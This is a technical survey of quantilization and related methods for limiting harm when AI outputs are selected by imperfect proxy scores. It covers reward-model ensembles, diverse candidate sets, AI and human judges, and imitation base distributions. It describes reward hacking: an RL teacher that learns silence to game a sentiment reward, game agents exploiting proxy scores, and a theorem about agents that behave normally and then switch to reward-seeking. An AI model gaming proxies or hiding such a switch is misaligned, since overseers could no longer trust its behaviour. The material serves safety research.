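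Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss when the system draws K candidates and returns the one with the highest average score. Their theorem, from August 2026, makes three assumptions. All members score on a common scale. The candidates come from a stated distribution on which the errors average zero, apart from an offset that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Finally, the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that large errors are no more common than a normal distribution with a known variance allows. If v is that variance for the average score, the expected loss of true value compared with the best of the K candidates is at most

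2·√(2·v·log K).

The proof uses the fact that the winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, so the winner's error exceeds the best candidate's error by at least the true value lost. The loss therefore can't be larger than the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, this gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 32 candidates, the limit on the loss is 5.3 for one reward model and 4.2 for four, and it stays above 3.7 however many models are used. With 1,024 candidates and four models, it is 5.9.

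Unlike quantilization, this theorem requires a limit on the tail. An outlier like the useless 5,000-word answer can violate that limit even if the error variance on ordinary answers is modest. The theorem also covers searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates, but only if the same limit holds at every step, given the earlier candidates and scores. A generator that learns to exploit its judges can break that condition.

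Afrin and Shihab offer a second guarantee that drops the tail assumption and instead requires scores within a fixed range and two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. They tested it on GSM8K, using 80 prompts for the estimate, and every limit was as wide as the range itself. They calculate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs of answers.

In a direct test of ensembles, SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K question. Averaging the scores of five reward models picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the 120 test questions, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single reward model. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 percent. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the reward models by their error correlations gave 10.8 percent, which isn't a reliable improvement. Across all panels, using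 five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging reduced overestimation more clearly than it improved the choice of answers.

Arithmetic has an answer key, so errors shared across the ensemble can be detected. Afrin and Shihab studied what happens without one by comparing two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble, that could stand in for true value. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an ensemble that looks accurate by one model may look misleading by the other.

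## What each method guarantees, and who makes the final choice

A corrected score can still rank a harmful answer near the top. Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 plans, all equally likely. The 100 with the highest proxy scores consist of 95 ordinary plans with a true value of 10, three better ones with a true value of 14, and two *exploits*, which score well by doing something harmful. Each exploit does 50 units of hidden harm, which lowers its true value from 10 to −40. The reward model also overrates what exploits achieve, and one of them ranks first. No other plan does hidden harm.

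A maximizer returns the top exploit and gets −40. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the 100 plans at random, which gives an average true value of

(95 × 10 + 3 × 14 + 2 × (−40)) / 100 = 9.12.

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 2/100 × 50 = 1.0. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is 2/1,000 × 50 = 0.1, so the quantilizer is exactly at its limit of 1/q times the base distribution's cost. The better plans raise the quantilizer's average by only 0.12.

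Now suppose a search for diverse plans returns one of each kind. A perfect selector takes the better plan and gets 14. But this set always contains an exploit, and a random pick averages −5.3. A selector who takes the exploit with probability s, and otherwise the better plan, averages 14 − 54s. That beats the quantilizer only if s is below about 9 percent. If the selector can't tell the better plan from the ordinary one and picks between them at random, s has to be below 5.5 percent.

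The more harm an exploit does, the more reliable the selector has to be:

| Hidden cost of an exploit | Quantilizer's average true value | Highest s at which the selector does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.92 | 29% |
| 50 | 9.12 | 9.0% |
| 500 | 0.12 | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | −89.88 | 2.1% |

The last column approaches 2 percent, the rate at which the quantilizer picks an exploit. For very large harms, the selector therefore has to recognize exploits well enough to pick them less often than a random draw from the top 100 would.

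The comparison reverses if exploits are common. Suppose 60 of the top 100 plans are near-copies of one exploit, 37 are ordinary and three are better. The quantilizer now averages −19.88. A set with one plan of each kind still contains only one exploit, and the selector does better than the quantilizer even when choosing that exploit 62 percent of the time.

### A limit that holds for any way of choosing candidates

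A quantilizer that draws N answers and keeps the best few limits its expected hidden harm. The same limit applies to a varied candidate set, provided its members also come from N random draws and the final answer is chosen from them at random.

Suppose a system draws N answers from the base distribution, keeps k of them by any rule, and returns one of the k at random. Hidden costs are never negative, so the k answers together cost no more than all N did. A random pick from the k costs, on average, their total divided by k. Since N draws cost N times the base's expected cost on average,

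expected hidden cost ≤ (N/k) × the base's expected hidden cost.

The limit on expected harm is the same whether the k answers are chosen by score, by distance or by an adversary. A system that keeps the k highest-scoring answers approximates a quantilizer with q = k/N. With N = 30 and k = 3, its expected harm is at most ten times the base's, and the same is true of a system that keeps the k answers that differ most.

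If a selector makes the final choice, the limit on expected cost rises to N times the base's cost, because the chosen answer could carry the entire cost of all N draws. Narrowing the draws to a smaller candidate set doesn't lower this limit, since the harmful answer may be in that set. In the 1,000-plan example, 30 draws include at least one exploit 5.8 percent of the time. If the candidate set keeps an exploit whenever one is drawn and the selector always chooses it, the expected cost is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.0.

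Few selectors are that bad. If a selector picks any particular harmful candidate with probability at most s, the limit is s × N. This is lower than the limit for a random pick only if s is below 1/k, which is one in three for a set of three. N must include every draw made for the request, so a user who rejects a whole set and asks for another of the same size doubles N.

A solver that searches all possible plans without sampling has no such limit. Carey proves that if a strategy has any chance of choosing an action that the base distribution never produces, its worst-case loss is unlimited. Hop-Skip-Jump and constrained enumeration can easily return plans of this kind, since they use only constraints, scores and distances. Even when the base distribution can produce every plan, a solver that always returns the same plan can make that plan so much more likely than it was under the base distribution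 that the limit is useless.

Running the solver on a list of N sampled plans restores the limit, but the guarantee that some candidate is close to the best answer then applies only to the plans in the sample.

### Why looking for distance finds rare answers

How close the actual harm comes to the N/k limit depends on the selection rule. Keeping the three highest-scoring answers out of 30 draws raises the harm if harmful answers score well, while keeping the three most different answers raises it if harmful answers are unusual, even if their scores are mediocre. If the rule keeps every exploit that turns up, a random pick from the three has an expected harm of almost exactly 1.0, the most the limit allows.

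Rare answers tend to be far from the others because a common kind of answer usually has several near neighbours in the sample. Pietracaprina, Pucci and Zanon (2026), in *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification*, explain that the greedy rule, which keeps adding the answer farthest from those already chosen, therefore tends to return noisy points that represent the data poorly. Suppose a sample consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the number 100. Starting from 0, the rule adds 100 and then 10, so one of its three picks is the outlier. This would happen no matter how many more draws fell between 0 and 10.

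They study a version that forbids outliers, defined as the z points farthest from their nearest neighbours. Their algorithm first picks a larger preliminary set by the same greedy rule, which is guaranteed to include the outliers if they are isolated enough. It then uses nearest-neighbour distances to find and remove the outliers, and picks the final k from what is left. With z = 1 in the number example, the algorithm drops 100 and returns 0, 10 and 5.

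The filter works less well against exploits. If the sample also contains 101, then 100 is as close to 101 as 3 is to 4, so the filter keeps both. Two plans that use the same harmful trick would escape it for the same reason. The filter also treats unusually good answers like unusually bad ones, so it can remove the plan that made the search for variety worthwhile.

In other fields, people pick for variety in order to depart from the base frequencies. *MolPILE* (2025), which presents a large dataset of molecules for training neural networks, notes that a random subset follows the local density of the data and may favour molecules that are easy to make. The team therefore used diversity picking to choose subsets that better represent sparse regions. The same shift removes part of the protection for someone who relies on the base distribution to keep harm rare.

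### Drawing from everything near the best score

One variant of quantilization draws at random from all answers within a stated percentage of the best score. Like Hop-Skip-Jump, it uses the near-optimal set, but it leaves the final choice to chance. If it draws in proportion to base probability, it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution within that margin. The usual limit of 1/q then applies, but the designer hasn't chosen q and may not know it.

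In the 1,000-plan example, the result depends on how the scores are spaced. If the top exploit leads by more than the margin, the variant returns it every time and gets −40. If the margin contains both exploits and eight ordinary plans, the variant averages 0, with an expected hidden cost of 10. If it contains all 100 top plans, the variant is the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. If it contains 500 plans, the expected hidden cost is at most twice the base's.

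The two versions therefore tend to fail in different situations. When only one answer in 1,000 is any good, a 0.1-quantilizer returns a mediocre answer 99 percent of the time, while the variant can choose only from the good ones. When the answers closest to the top score are mostly exploits, the variant is more likely than the quantilizer to return one. If every high-scoring answer causes harm, both fail, and only a better scoring method would help.

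A simple rule partly combines the strengths of both methods. It samples from the near-optimal set if that set holds at least a fraction q of the base distribution, and otherwise from the top-quantile set. This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, which keeps a lone outlier from dominating the samples. But the rule also allows mediocre answers when good ones make up less than a fraction q of the base distribution.

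A percentage margin also needs a score with a meaningful zero. If the best score is 100, a margin of 5 percent admits answers that score 95 or more. Adding 100 to every score raises the best to 200 and the cutoff to 190, which admits answers that used to score 90. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so the margin should be a fixed number of points.

The variant is most promising for goals with a known maximum. Suppose a system gets full marks for making one paperclip and no extra marks for making more, and its designers leave it some metal and simple tools. The designers can be fairly confident that at least one safe plan earns full marks, and there are probably many similar plans. A plan drawn at random from those scoring near the maximum then has a good chance of being safe. This still depends on people correctly predicting that safe plans exist, and on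 those plans being common in the distribution the system draws from.

### Spreading out inside the top-quantile set

A designer who wants variety without a full search can draw several answers from the top-quantile set and then pick the ones that differ most. In the 1,000-plan example, suppose the system draws ten different plans at random from the top 100 and chooses three that include one of each kind present. The table compares this with searching all 100 plans for one of each kind, and with offering three random plans from the 100. The last column shows how often a selector can take an exploit when one is offered and still match the quantilizer's 9.12, assuming the selector otherwise takes the best plan offered.

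| Candidate set | Chance that it contains an exploit | Perfect selector | Random pick | Tolerable rate of taking an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind from all 100 | 100% | 14 | −5.3 | 9% |
| Three varied plans out of ten draws | 19% | 11.1 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Three random plans | 6% | 10.4 | 9.1 | 41% |

Choosing varied candidates from a larger pool increases both the possible gain from a good selector and the possible loss from a poor one. With ten draws, a random pick from the three chosen candidates has an expected hidden cost of 3.2, more than three times the quantilizer's, even though every candidate came from the quantilizer's top-quantile set. Choosing for variety has raised the expected cost most of the way to the maximum that ten draws allow.

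Another way to combine distance and score is to require a minimum distance, as constrained enumeration does. *Illuminating the Diversity-Fitness Trade-Off in Black-Box Optimization* (2024) applies this to an already scored pool, looking for the k points with the best average score that are at least the required distance apart. Extra distance doesn't improve an outlier's chance of selection, so this method picks fewer rare answers than maximizing distance does. However, it favours the highest scores, so it would usually include the top-ranked exploit if the pool contained it. According to the paper, both the distance and the number of points can be hard to choose in advance.

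A selector can also have a veto instead of a choice. The quantilizer draws one plan, the selector accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the quantilizer draws again. Suppose the selector misses one exploit in five but never rejects a harmless plan. The average true value then rises from the quantilizer's 9.12 to 9.92, and exploits fall from 2 percent to 0.4 percent of accepted plans. In the worst case, a selector who accepts a fraction A of the draws, but accepts the wrong ones, raises the limit on hidden cost from 1/q to 1/(qA) times the base's. A veto also loses most of the benefit of the rare better plans, because the selector never compares plans side by side.

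Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, take the opposite approach to variety and discard rare answers before choosing several. Their system draws N answers, keeps those that came up often enough, and hands on the k of these with the highest proxy scores. They assume that one answer is correct, with a true value of 1, and they count only the best of the k, as if a perfect selector made the final choice. The expected shortfall from the correct answer is then at most a constant times

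ε_opt + ε·√(C/k),

where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution, ε_opt is its error on the correct answer, and the correct answer appears once in C draws on average.

The formula includes k because several mistakes have to happen at once. If the correct answer passes the frequency filter but misses the final list, k other answers must have outscored it, so the reward model overrated all of them. These answers also passed the filter, so none is very rare, and each large error adds noticeably to the average squared error. If we ignore ε_opt and the constant, the shortfall for ε = 0.1 and C = 25 is 0.5 with one candidate and 0.25 with four.

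Without the filter, best-of-N's worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to ε·√(N/k) until it reaches the largest value the reward scale allows. In experiments on maths problems, Di and colleagues found that their method outperformed both best-of-N and majority voting, which returns the most frequent answers.

The filter suits tasks where the same answer recurs. Two essays are almost never identical, so a system would have to group them by meaning first. Filtering plans by kind would remove the exploits from the 1,000-plan example, but also the better plans, which are nearly as rare, so even a perfect selector would be left with 10.

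### How well AI judges choose

A language model often acts as the selector, since people can't read several candidates for every request. Such judges do well when each answer is clearly right or wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model, which classified 96.5 percent of answers correctly on average and 92.7 percent at worst. An error rate of 3.5 percent would be below the 9 percent threshold above. But two judges with similar accuracy could differ widely in leniency, and switching models changed accuracy on ambiguous items by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

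Choosing the best of several acceptable answers is harder. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the dataset. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick. It achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement a perfect selector would have made over choosing at random.

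An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers. Much of that agreement was about which prompts had good answers. Choosing the best answer requires comparing answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs it compared were tied. If four answers have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, picking one at random gives an expected value of 0.74.

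The same judge did much better when it compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and increased the share of the possible improvement captured from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Some pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the overall task easier. Where separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge chose correctly 78.5 percent of the time, ranging from 66.3 percent for small differences to 94.1 percent for large ones. Landesberg warns that the gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

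In the 1,000-plan example, a selector choosing between one plan of each kind has to capture 75 percent of the possible improvement over a random pick to match the quantilizer. Neither scoring method reached that level. The main test may understate how well they would do on these plans, because its four answers came from closely related models and were probably much more alike than an exploit and an ordinary plan. It may also overstate their performance, since nobody had selected the answers for their ability to fool an evaluator. An exploit reaches the candidate set because one reward model has already overrated it, and a judge with similar training may share that error.

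More candidates give a judge more opportunities to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents, which search for evidence and write up an answer. Judges did worse when they picked a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they scored it against one alternative at a time. The decline was largest when they compared long records of how the agents had worked. Some decline is expected even if a judge is equally accurate on each comparison. A judge that chooses correctly in 90 percent of single comparisons, with independent errors, would pick the right answer over five alternatives only 59 percent of the time.

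An unreliable judge can choose worse than a simple rule that uses no judge. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a language model chose among four answers to each of the 30 questions in the final test, which required combining several facts. It got three right, compared with four for taking the first answer and six for a majority vote. When the same judge could overrule a default choice only with a certificate based on evidence, the number correct rose to eight. A test this small is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the results fit the case for giving an unreliable selector limited authority.

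### How well people choose

The original reason for offering people alternatives was that they may know about problems no reward model has learned. But experts often disagree about which answer is better. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a test in which five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge matched an individual expert's choice 68 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 54 to 80 percent), and two experts matched each other less often. The judge agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

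Clearer criteria don't always remove the disagreement. *PRBench* (2025) had experts mark answers to professional questions against detailed lists of criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best AI judge agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.605. On other material, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found a kappa of 0.801 between people, and 27 of 54 AI judges reached a human level of agreement. Both papers measured agreement on marking individual answers, not on choosing among several.

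A recommendation from the system can also make people worse at spotting its mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made the wrong decision more often than people who saw no suggestion. The tutors were less prone to this in most conditions. Showing a selector which candidate has the highest proxy score is similar to giving them a recommendation, which is a reason to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates.

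Explaining each candidate may not help people choose better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when the predictions came with explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory, and participants judged one prediction at a time instead of choosing from a set. When people choose from a set of plans, a persuasive explanation for each one could help a plan that exploits errors in the reward model as much as it helps the others.

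A selector must be willing to reject answers, whether by using a veto or by turning down a set with no good candidates. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions but were correct less often. Paying them for accuracy made them follow the advice less and improved their results, but they still withheld answers far less often than people without access to AI.

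## Whether a neural model can serve as the trusted distribution

Quantilizing multiplies the expected hidden cost of the base distribution by at most 1/q, so the bound is useful only if that cost is low to begin with. In the example with 1,000 plans, two were exploits by assumption. When the base is a language model, nobody can list the possible answers or count the harmful ones. Demski and Garrabrant, who find quantilization appealing in some ways, ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error.

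One way to justify trusting a neural model as the base distribution is to label a sample of its answers and estimate the hidden cost directly. This works for any generator, but ruling out rare disasters takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labels. Another way is to argue from the people the model imitates. Careful professionals rarely write disastrous letters, so a model that writes as they do should rarely write them either. This argument holds only if the imitation is very good.

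### What imitation error adds

Let T be the distribution of answers that trusted people would write, and M the model's distribution. The *total variation* t between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. If trusted people write rude letters 2 percent of the time and the model 5 percent, t is at least 0.03.

Suppose people's answers have an expected hidden cost of k, and no answer costs more than C. Compared with T, the model can shift at most a share t of the probability from harmless answers to answers that cost C. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most k + tC. Quantilizing multiplies that by at most 1/q, so

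expected hidden cost after quantilizing ≤ (k + tC)/q.

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, perfect imitation would give a limit of 1. If t = 0.001 and C = 50, the limit rises to 1.5, which is tolerable. If C is instead 1,000,000, the limit rises to 10,001, of which people's own behaviour accounts for only 1.

Taylor's theorem doesn't need a largest possible cost, C, because k already includes the rare, huge harms in the true base distribution. With an imitation, the bound must include C, since the extra probability could fall on the worst answers. This extra probability also loosens the bound on the chance of disaster. If people would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a t of 0.001 raises a 0.01-quantilizer's bound from 0.01 percent to about 10 percent.

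Most imitation errors are harmless, such as a misplaced comma, and the worst case requires all the extra probability to fall on the most harmful answers. To rule out the worst case, a designer needs to limit how much more likely the model makes any answer than people do. If that ratio never exceeded R, the limit would be Rk/q, however large C is. But R is infinite if the model sometimes writes even one answer that people never write.

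### How small errors add up

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Their initial training reduces the KL divergence between people's text and the model's predictions. This divergence is the average of log(people's probability / model's probability) over human text. For a whole answer, it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a hypothetical divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

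Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation:

t ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

With k = 0.1, C = 50 and q = 0.1, the limit on hidden cost is about 355, seven times the largest cost any answer can have.

The inequality is not overly loose here. An imitator that writes exactly like people 37 percent of the time, and otherwise produces answers no person would write, also has a divergence of about 1 nat, and its t is 0.63. If the same divergence comes instead from a slight, steady bias in every token, t is still about 0.52.

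To get t down to 0.001 by this route, the error would have to be at most 2 billionths of a nat per token. Developers couldn't verify this from the training loss, because the loss is the sum of the model's error and the unpredictability of the text, and nobody knows how unpredictable human text is.

The argument works better for short outputs. If a model only has to approve or refuse a refund, an error of 0.001 nats for the whole decision limits t to 0.022. For long answers, imitation gives some reason for confidence but no useful bound, so a designer has to measure the model's hidden cost directly.

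### Whole answers and single tokens

A quantilizer that limits the density ratio of each token does not keep the same limit on complete answers, because the ratios multiply across tokens. To keep the ratio for a 1,000-token answer at 10, the ratio per token could be at most 1.0023. The quantilizer could then discard only the worst 0.23 percent of the probability at each step.

Quantilizing an answer in larger pieces loses less of the gain in score. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of the scores of its four paragraphs, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Drawing each paragraph from its top 56 percent limits the overall probability ratio to 10 and raises the average total by 28 points. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete answers has the same limit and raises it by 35 points. Working by paragraph takes fewer samples, but it needs a reward model that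 can score an unfinished answer sensibly, and many flaws only show at the end.

The way a system samples from the model matters for the same reason. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest. If they keep 90 percent of the probability each time, a token can become 1.11 times as likely, and a 1,000-token answer can become more than 10^45 times as likely. Dropping unlikely tokens often improves the text, but it changes the distribution the model learned. Estimates of hidden cost should therefore use answers sampled with the same settings users will get.

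### When the imitator is too accurate

A quantilizer needs variety in its base distribution as well as accuracy, and better prediction can reduce that variety. Given enough detail about a person and a situation, an excellent predictor might put 99 percent of the probability on one letter. A 0.1-quantilizer would then return that letter at least 90 percent of the time. The probability of all other outputs together can rise from 1 percent to as much as 10 percent, and those outputs may be mostly prediction errors rather than letters the person might have written.

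One proposal is to vary the circumstances and predict what the person would do in each. Someone who reads the options in a different order, feels slightly colder or has just thought of a random word might come up with another plan. People often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they considered it and found it bad. But some variations are unhelpful, such as changing the temperature of the room when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, which leads to worse decisions.

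A base distribution that covers many people has variety, but k is then the average hidden cost for the whole group, including its most careless members. A prompt that describes the author in detail narrows the distribution again.

### How optimization can exploit an imitator's uncertainty

An imitator's probabilities reflect both how much people's behaviour varies and how much the training data leave uncertain. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning can exploit this uncertainty, even with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the imitator.

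One problem is that two small KL divergences don't always add up to a small one. Suppose an imitator matches people except that it threatens a customer with probability 1 in 1,000, which people never do. People's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes makes these threats.

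Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves its starting weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the recorded behaviour.
2. Make a copy with one added instruction: after a certain event, switch to whatever earns the most reward.
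3. If the event has never happened, both versions have predicted the data equally well, so the data can't count against the copy.
4. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the copies together keep a share of at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

An agent can therefore behave normally until the event and then pursue maximum reward for as long as it runs, with a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits. This bound doesn't depend on how well the recorded people behaved. It can be small because a program that sums rewards is very short and the event may be simple to describe.

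More data helps very little. As more events occur, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that chooses among whole courses of action limits the damage better. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to switching to reward-seeking, which corresponds to Δ ≈ 20. A 0.01-quantilizer raises that to at most one in 10,000, whereas an agent constrained only by a KL limit can switch with certainty once the limit reaches about 14 nats. The quantilizer could still switch far more often than the people being imitated, who never would.

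*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, puts the two rules on a common scale. With the average taken over answers after selection, it uses the family

D_α = log(average of (density ratio)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + chi-squared divergence) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the best rule under a penalty on that limit is a quantilizer. A higher α gives more weight to the rare answers that selection boosts most.

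Total variation helps calculate the effect of imitation error, but it is a bad limit on selection. An agent allowed a total variation of 0.01 can take the top-scoring action an extra 1 percent of the time, even if no person would ever take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even when the imitation is perfect, the only actions that become more likely under such a limit are those that maximize expected reward.

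### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether the problem appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023, as the imitator. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

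The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because empty replies are short, more of them fit into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself gave more silence a high probability, so the agent could continue the pattern with little further divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token was lower, but silences were at least as common.

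GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent. The team kept only three training runs for each limit.

The result suggests that Mixtral gives this odd pattern more probability than real conversations would justify. A total divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the imitator produces roughly once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, but this is a guess, as they didn't count.

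These limits are much looser than a typical quantilizer's. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats, while 10 and 20 nats correspond to q of about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million. The experiment is good evidence that an imitator can assign too much probability to simple behaviour that people don't show, but it doesn't measure how often a mild quantilizer would return that behaviour. It also didn't test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

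### An imitator that never exceeds its source

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis a clerk approves a refund with probability 0.9 and refuses it with probability 0.1, while under another the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and leaves the decision to a person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

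If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Designers can make this condition as probable as they like by keeping more hypotheses, provided the correct one is on the original list. A quantilizer built on this imitator would regain the k/q limit, with no term for the largest possible cost. It would have to ask a person for help more often when the imitator's probabilities for all actions add up to little. With q = 0.1 and a total of only 0.04, for example, it could act 40 percent of the time and would ask for help otherwise.

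The number of requests for help need not be overwhelming. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite. This allows, for example, a probability of 1/√n at the nth decision, which gives about 200 requests in the first 10,000 decisions.

However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. A set of several models could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* runs on current hardware, but it lowers the score of unusual answers and does not change their base probability.

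### Carey's experiments with recorded players

The best direct evidence on quantilizers with a learned base is from 2019 and concerns games. Carey collected recordings of people playing three of them and gave each game a proxy score that differed from true value:

| Game | Recordings | Proxy score | True value | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
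| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each game he trained one neural network to imitate all the recordings, and others, the quantilizers, to imitate only the fraction q with the highest proxy scores. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning programs. He reported results for the imitators and quantilizers over five random seeds.

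The quantilizers achieved more true value than the maximizers in all three games, but they did not consistently beat imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better than the imitator, while those with larger q were about equal to it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applied, because the omitted penalty could only lower true value. The disappointing result there doesn't contradict the guarantee, since the networks only approximated quantilizers. Even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. Selecting better recordings apparently didn't produce networks that scored better, so the trial couldn't show what an exact quantilizer would have gained or lost.

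The shortage of data may explain part of this. At q = 0.01, the network would learn from 38 recordings in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The paper's text gives the tested range of q as 0.125 to 0.5, but its figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only clear win over imitation was at 0.01, which is outside the range in the text.

The Hopper result also depends partly on the choice of game. Among the human players, leaning forward correlated with doing well, so the recordings with the top proxy scores showed better play. Players could push each joint forward, backward or not at all, but the Hopper program applied the average of the predicted movements instead of drawing one at random. If the network gave equal chances to pushing forward and backward, the joint didn't move, even if no player had kept it still. The success therefore supports training on the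 best demonstrations more than it supports the random draw that the theorem depends on.

Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at a form of quantilization in 2017, for planning with a learned simulator. They used it because plans that maximize predicted success tend to exploit the simulator's errors, but they didn't analyse in much detail why it helped.

No one seems to have published a test of a q-quantilizer that uses a language model as its base distribution. The closest experiments use best-of-n, soft best-of-n and pessimistic scores, but none of them tests whether hidden harm stays within 1/q times the base model's.

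### Is filtering a language model worth it?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post by Adam Jermyn, argues that quantilizing a language model gains little. A developer could train the model on human writing and then prompt it to continue a plan by a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single sample from the model is about as safe and useful as asking a random person who fits that description. Such a person is unlikely to take over the world, but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. There is also some risk that the model will imitate an author who only thinks they are good, since the prompt fits that author just as well.

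Asking the model for answers by an extremely capable author makes them more useful and more dangerous. A brilliant biologist, for example, might invent something wonderful that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Drawing many answers and keeping the best increases both effects. The best answer may read like the work of a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive today, or like the best work of the same brilliant biologist's career. It might even be text in the voice of a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

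Stronger selection also takes much more computing power. Drawing 1/q answers gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 1,000 draws give about 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many draws. Jermyn suspects that the same computing power would achieve more if it were used to train a larger model for longer.

Taylor's limit applies to the strange authors, but it is relative to the model with the prompt it actually receives. If prompting were exact probabilistic conditioning, asking for a kind of author who wrote one in 1,000 texts could make a harmful answer up to 1,000 times as likely as without the prompt, and adding a 0.1-quantilizer would raise that factor to 10,000. Real models don't condition exactly on their prompts, so even that limit isn't certain, and changing the prompt means measuring the hidden cost again.

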